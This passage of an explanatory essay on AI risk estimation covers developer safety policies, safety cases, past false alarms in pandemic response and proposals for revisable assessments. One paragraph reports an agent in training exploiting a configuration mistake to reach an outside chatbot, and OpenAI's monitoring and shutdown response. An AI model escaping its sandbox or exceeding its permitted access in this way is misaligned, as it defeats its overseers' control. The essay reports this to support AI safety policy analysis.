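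The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds, the median was 17%. Even a company that matched the best of the 12 companies' commitments on every point would have scored only 39% in that area, the lowest such figure in the four areas reviewed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Unless a company defines that level, outsiders cannot tell whether its margin is wide enough. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

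### Company policies at the end of 2026

Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under earlier policies, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes recommendations for the whole industry and provides for a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with provision for external review of the reports. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

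The person who led the change defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post concedes that the new policy moves away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise the old ones and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Flexibility helps when an estimate is likely to move, because a fixed rule may force a costly pause over a test result that later proves wrong. But a company under commercial pressure can use the same flexibility to explain away a result that is right. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

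Anthropic has kept revising the policy and was using version 3.4 in December 2026. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to oversee the company independently of its investors, has been able to request external review of the Risk Reports.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A verdict on either danger may differ from the previous one because the threshold changed. Another rating rose because of new evidence. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" after the year's hacking incidents.

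The same report downgraded one of Anthropic's own verdicts from February. It disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An early precaution protects people only where it is switched on, so an estimate of risk can be wrong even if the estimate of the model's ability is right.

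On 30 November, nine months after it moved away from its commitment to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the chance. In the decision rule, p is the probability if nobody acts, but people who quote a single "risk from AI" often don't say which precautions they are assuming.

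*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has been working towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

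A safety case requires the developer to produce evidence that a model is safe, so a weak test should count against release. Under a capability threshold, a weak test leads to no action, because the developer acts only when a test shows danger. A safety case that relies on the model being unable to do something can fail when testers with better tools find that the model can do it. One that relies on safeguards is less exposed to changing estimates, although a more capable model may also be better at getting round the safeguards.

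OpenAI described its current practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and another before public release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

The same news report describes an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If a risk has been underestimated, for whatever reason, being able to stop the model quickly limits the harm.

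### The case against raising every estimate

If early estimates of ability usually rise, developers and officials might decide to raise them all by default. The best-known warning against this is the US response to swine flu in 1976. In February, doctors found a new swine flu virus at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where one soldier had died. Experts thought the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country, and Congress provided about $135 million.

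Vaccination began on 1 October. By then the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, and the virus had not spread beyond the base. The pandemic never came, and in December officials stopped the programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About 45 million people had received the vaccine, and it had caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 of them, or about 450 in all.

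Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the US government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to in March and for setting no point at which to reconsider. They did not conclude that officials should have ignored the virus. Making the vaccine was urgent because it would take months. Injecting people could not be undone, and it could wait for evidence that the virus was spreading. By treating these as one decision, officials gave up the chance to stop after making the vaccine.

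A false alarm may also make people less willing to act next time. In the example above, acting on a 6% risk prevents an expected loss of 6 and costs 5, for a net gain of 1. But there is a 94% chance that the harm would not have happened even without action. If each apparent false alarm does damage worth 2 by making people ignore the next warning, the expected damage is 1.88, which outweighs the gain, so acting is no longer worthwhile. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may have done this kind of damage, since critics cited it for years as an example of hype.

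The response to swine flu in 2009 is harder to judge. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, and several rich countries ordered vaccine for most of their people. As estimates of the death rate fell, demand for the vaccine collapsed. France had ordered 94 million doses, but cancelled about 50 million of them and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. In Finland and Sweden, researchers later linked one of the vaccines to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

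However, the pandemic was real, and researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide in its first year, most of them under 65. In the United States, much of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, too late for many of the people who needed it. A government that had waited for a firm death rate would have protected even fewer. The orders turned out to be larger than the virus warranted, but France managed to cancel half of its order, whereas the planners of 1976 could not undo vaccinations already given.

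In 2011, an independent committee chaired by Fineberg reviewed WHO's response. It found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the organisation for lacking a consistent way to measure severity. WHO's definition of a pandemic depended on how widely a virus had spread, while many people took the word to mean a very deadly disease. Some of the lost trust therefore came from confusing spread with severity, rather than from a bad estimate of either.

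In AI, overreaction mostly harms people who use the models for legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to hacking. The safeguards could also slow defenders who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Tripling every estimate by default would extend these problems to models that pose little danger. It would also be wrong for estimates of practical harm, several of which have fallen.

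### Preparing for harm instead of predicting it

Some people think that governments rely too much on estimates. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of the UK, where pandemic influenza was at the top of the official risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners correctly predicted a pandemic, but they had prepared for influenza, and those preparations did not suit Covid-19, which people could spread without having symptoms.

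An early estimate that is too low can also keep a danger out of official planning, so that nobody prepares for it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years.

The researchers propose that governments imagine a wide range of AI crises and ask which abilities would help in many of them, such as mobilising institutions quickly or acting jointly with other countries. In their pilot, these two abilities ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, which suggests that a government could start building them before anyone agrees on how likely each crisis is. But the researchers rated only 13 of 65 government abilities, at most twice each, and they call the ranking tentative.

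Hacking offers some support for this view. The NCSC judged that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in late 2026, and following it makes a company safer however capable the models turn out to be.

But resilience has its own weaknesses. In the pilot, some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 rated abilities at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. A country also cannot prepare generously for everything, so it still has to estimate the dangers to decide how to divide the money. Resilience seems most useful where the estimate is least reliable and the damage is recoverable, but it is a poor substitute for prevention when recovery would be impossible.

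### How often warnings turn out to be false

False alarms seem to be less common than people who fear overreaction often assume. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 alleged false alarms for the 2013 volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They found only four that were false alarms and had led to unnecessary regulation: the 1976 vaccination programme, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the crop disease southern corn leaf blight. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or authorities had never acted on the warning. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precautions.

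Their review shows that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings are false, because all 88 were cases that somebody had already called false alarms. The count also depends on the definition, which excludes warnings that frightened people but led to no regulation, although these could still damage trust. Most of the cases concern health and the environment, where researchers often have decades to study a danger, while an AI model may be obsolete within a year.

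A sensible policy will produce many false alarms. If a disaster would cost 100 and a precaution costs 5, twenty precautions cost as much as one disaster, so it is worth acting even if 19 warnings in 20 come to nothing. Counting the false alarms without comparing the costs would make this policy look foolish. A warning can also appear false because it led to safeguards that prevented the disaster. But anyone can use this argument to defend any precaution, so it needs separate evidence that the safeguards stopped something, such as records of blocked attacks.

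Past false alarms and underestimates don't justify applying the same correction to every first estimate. A developer who tested a model's hacking ability with a small token budget has good reason to expect a higher score later, but someone who has only a forecast of how much harm a new technology will do has much less reason to raise that estimate.

### Estimates that are easier to act on

Testers could make drift less misleading by publishing a curve instead of a single score. If a model's success rate climbs from 5% to 30% as its token budget grows, as in AISI's example, the whole curve gives a government much more information than either figure alone. Officials can choose the point that matches what a likely attacker could spend and see whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. A later run with a larger budget would extend the curve without contradicting the earlier figures.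 Larger budgets cost more to run, and a token curve doesn't show the effect of better tools or fine-tuning, so testers would need to report those effects separately.

Repeated trials would help in estimating uplift. One of the researchers who ran the biology trial proposes, in an essay published by METR, running trials about every six months, separately from product launches. Such trials take too long to fit before each release, since a developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. Regular trials could check whether the quick benchmark tests used at each release still predict what people can do with a model's help.

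The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. According to the essay, the main obstacle is the need for skilled staff, since the work took four people more than a year. Adding another model to a trial is relatively cheap once participants have signed up.

Trials on this schedule would still be slow to detect moderate effects. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of novices who complete all the core tasks would take nearly six times as many people as the original trial. At one trial of that size every six months, this would take almost three years, and the models would keep changing in the meantime. Fewer, larger trials would measure each generation of models better but leave longer gaps between results. The essay also limits its proposal to releases that a developer can reverse. A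 somewhat higher risk for a few months may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, but nobody can do that once a model's weights are published.

Researchers should also register forecasts before each trial, as they did for the biology trial. Without those forecasts, many people might have said afterwards that they had expected the result. Registered forecasts would also provide the record needed to calculate a correction factor, with every estimate included and not just the ones that moved a long way. Developers could also write down in advance what they would do after each possible result, which would make it harder to reinterpret an inconvenient result just before a launch.

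Safeguards take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to prove the need will be late. The METR essay recommends deciding when to start developing a safeguard separately from when to switch it on. Starting early also gives engineers time to reduce the number of legitimate questions that the safeguard blocks. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of automating the search for weaknesses in its chemical and biological classifiers. The automated method was to match all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months ahead of its deadline.

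Finally, an assessment could have an expiry date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with EU and Californian law, includes something close to this. OpenAI will reconsider its reports on models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months may be too long for a claim about the best models in general, because horizons will more than triple in that time if they keep doubling every 3.6 months. A claim about one model can last longer, but it should expire early if somebody publishes a much better scaffold or a cheaper way to fine-tune the model.

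An expiry date has little effect unless the developer also decides what happens when it passes. If the model stays available until somebody finds time to test it again, the developer loses nothing by delaying. Suspending access to the riskiest features until the new assessment is ready gives the developer a reason to finish on time.
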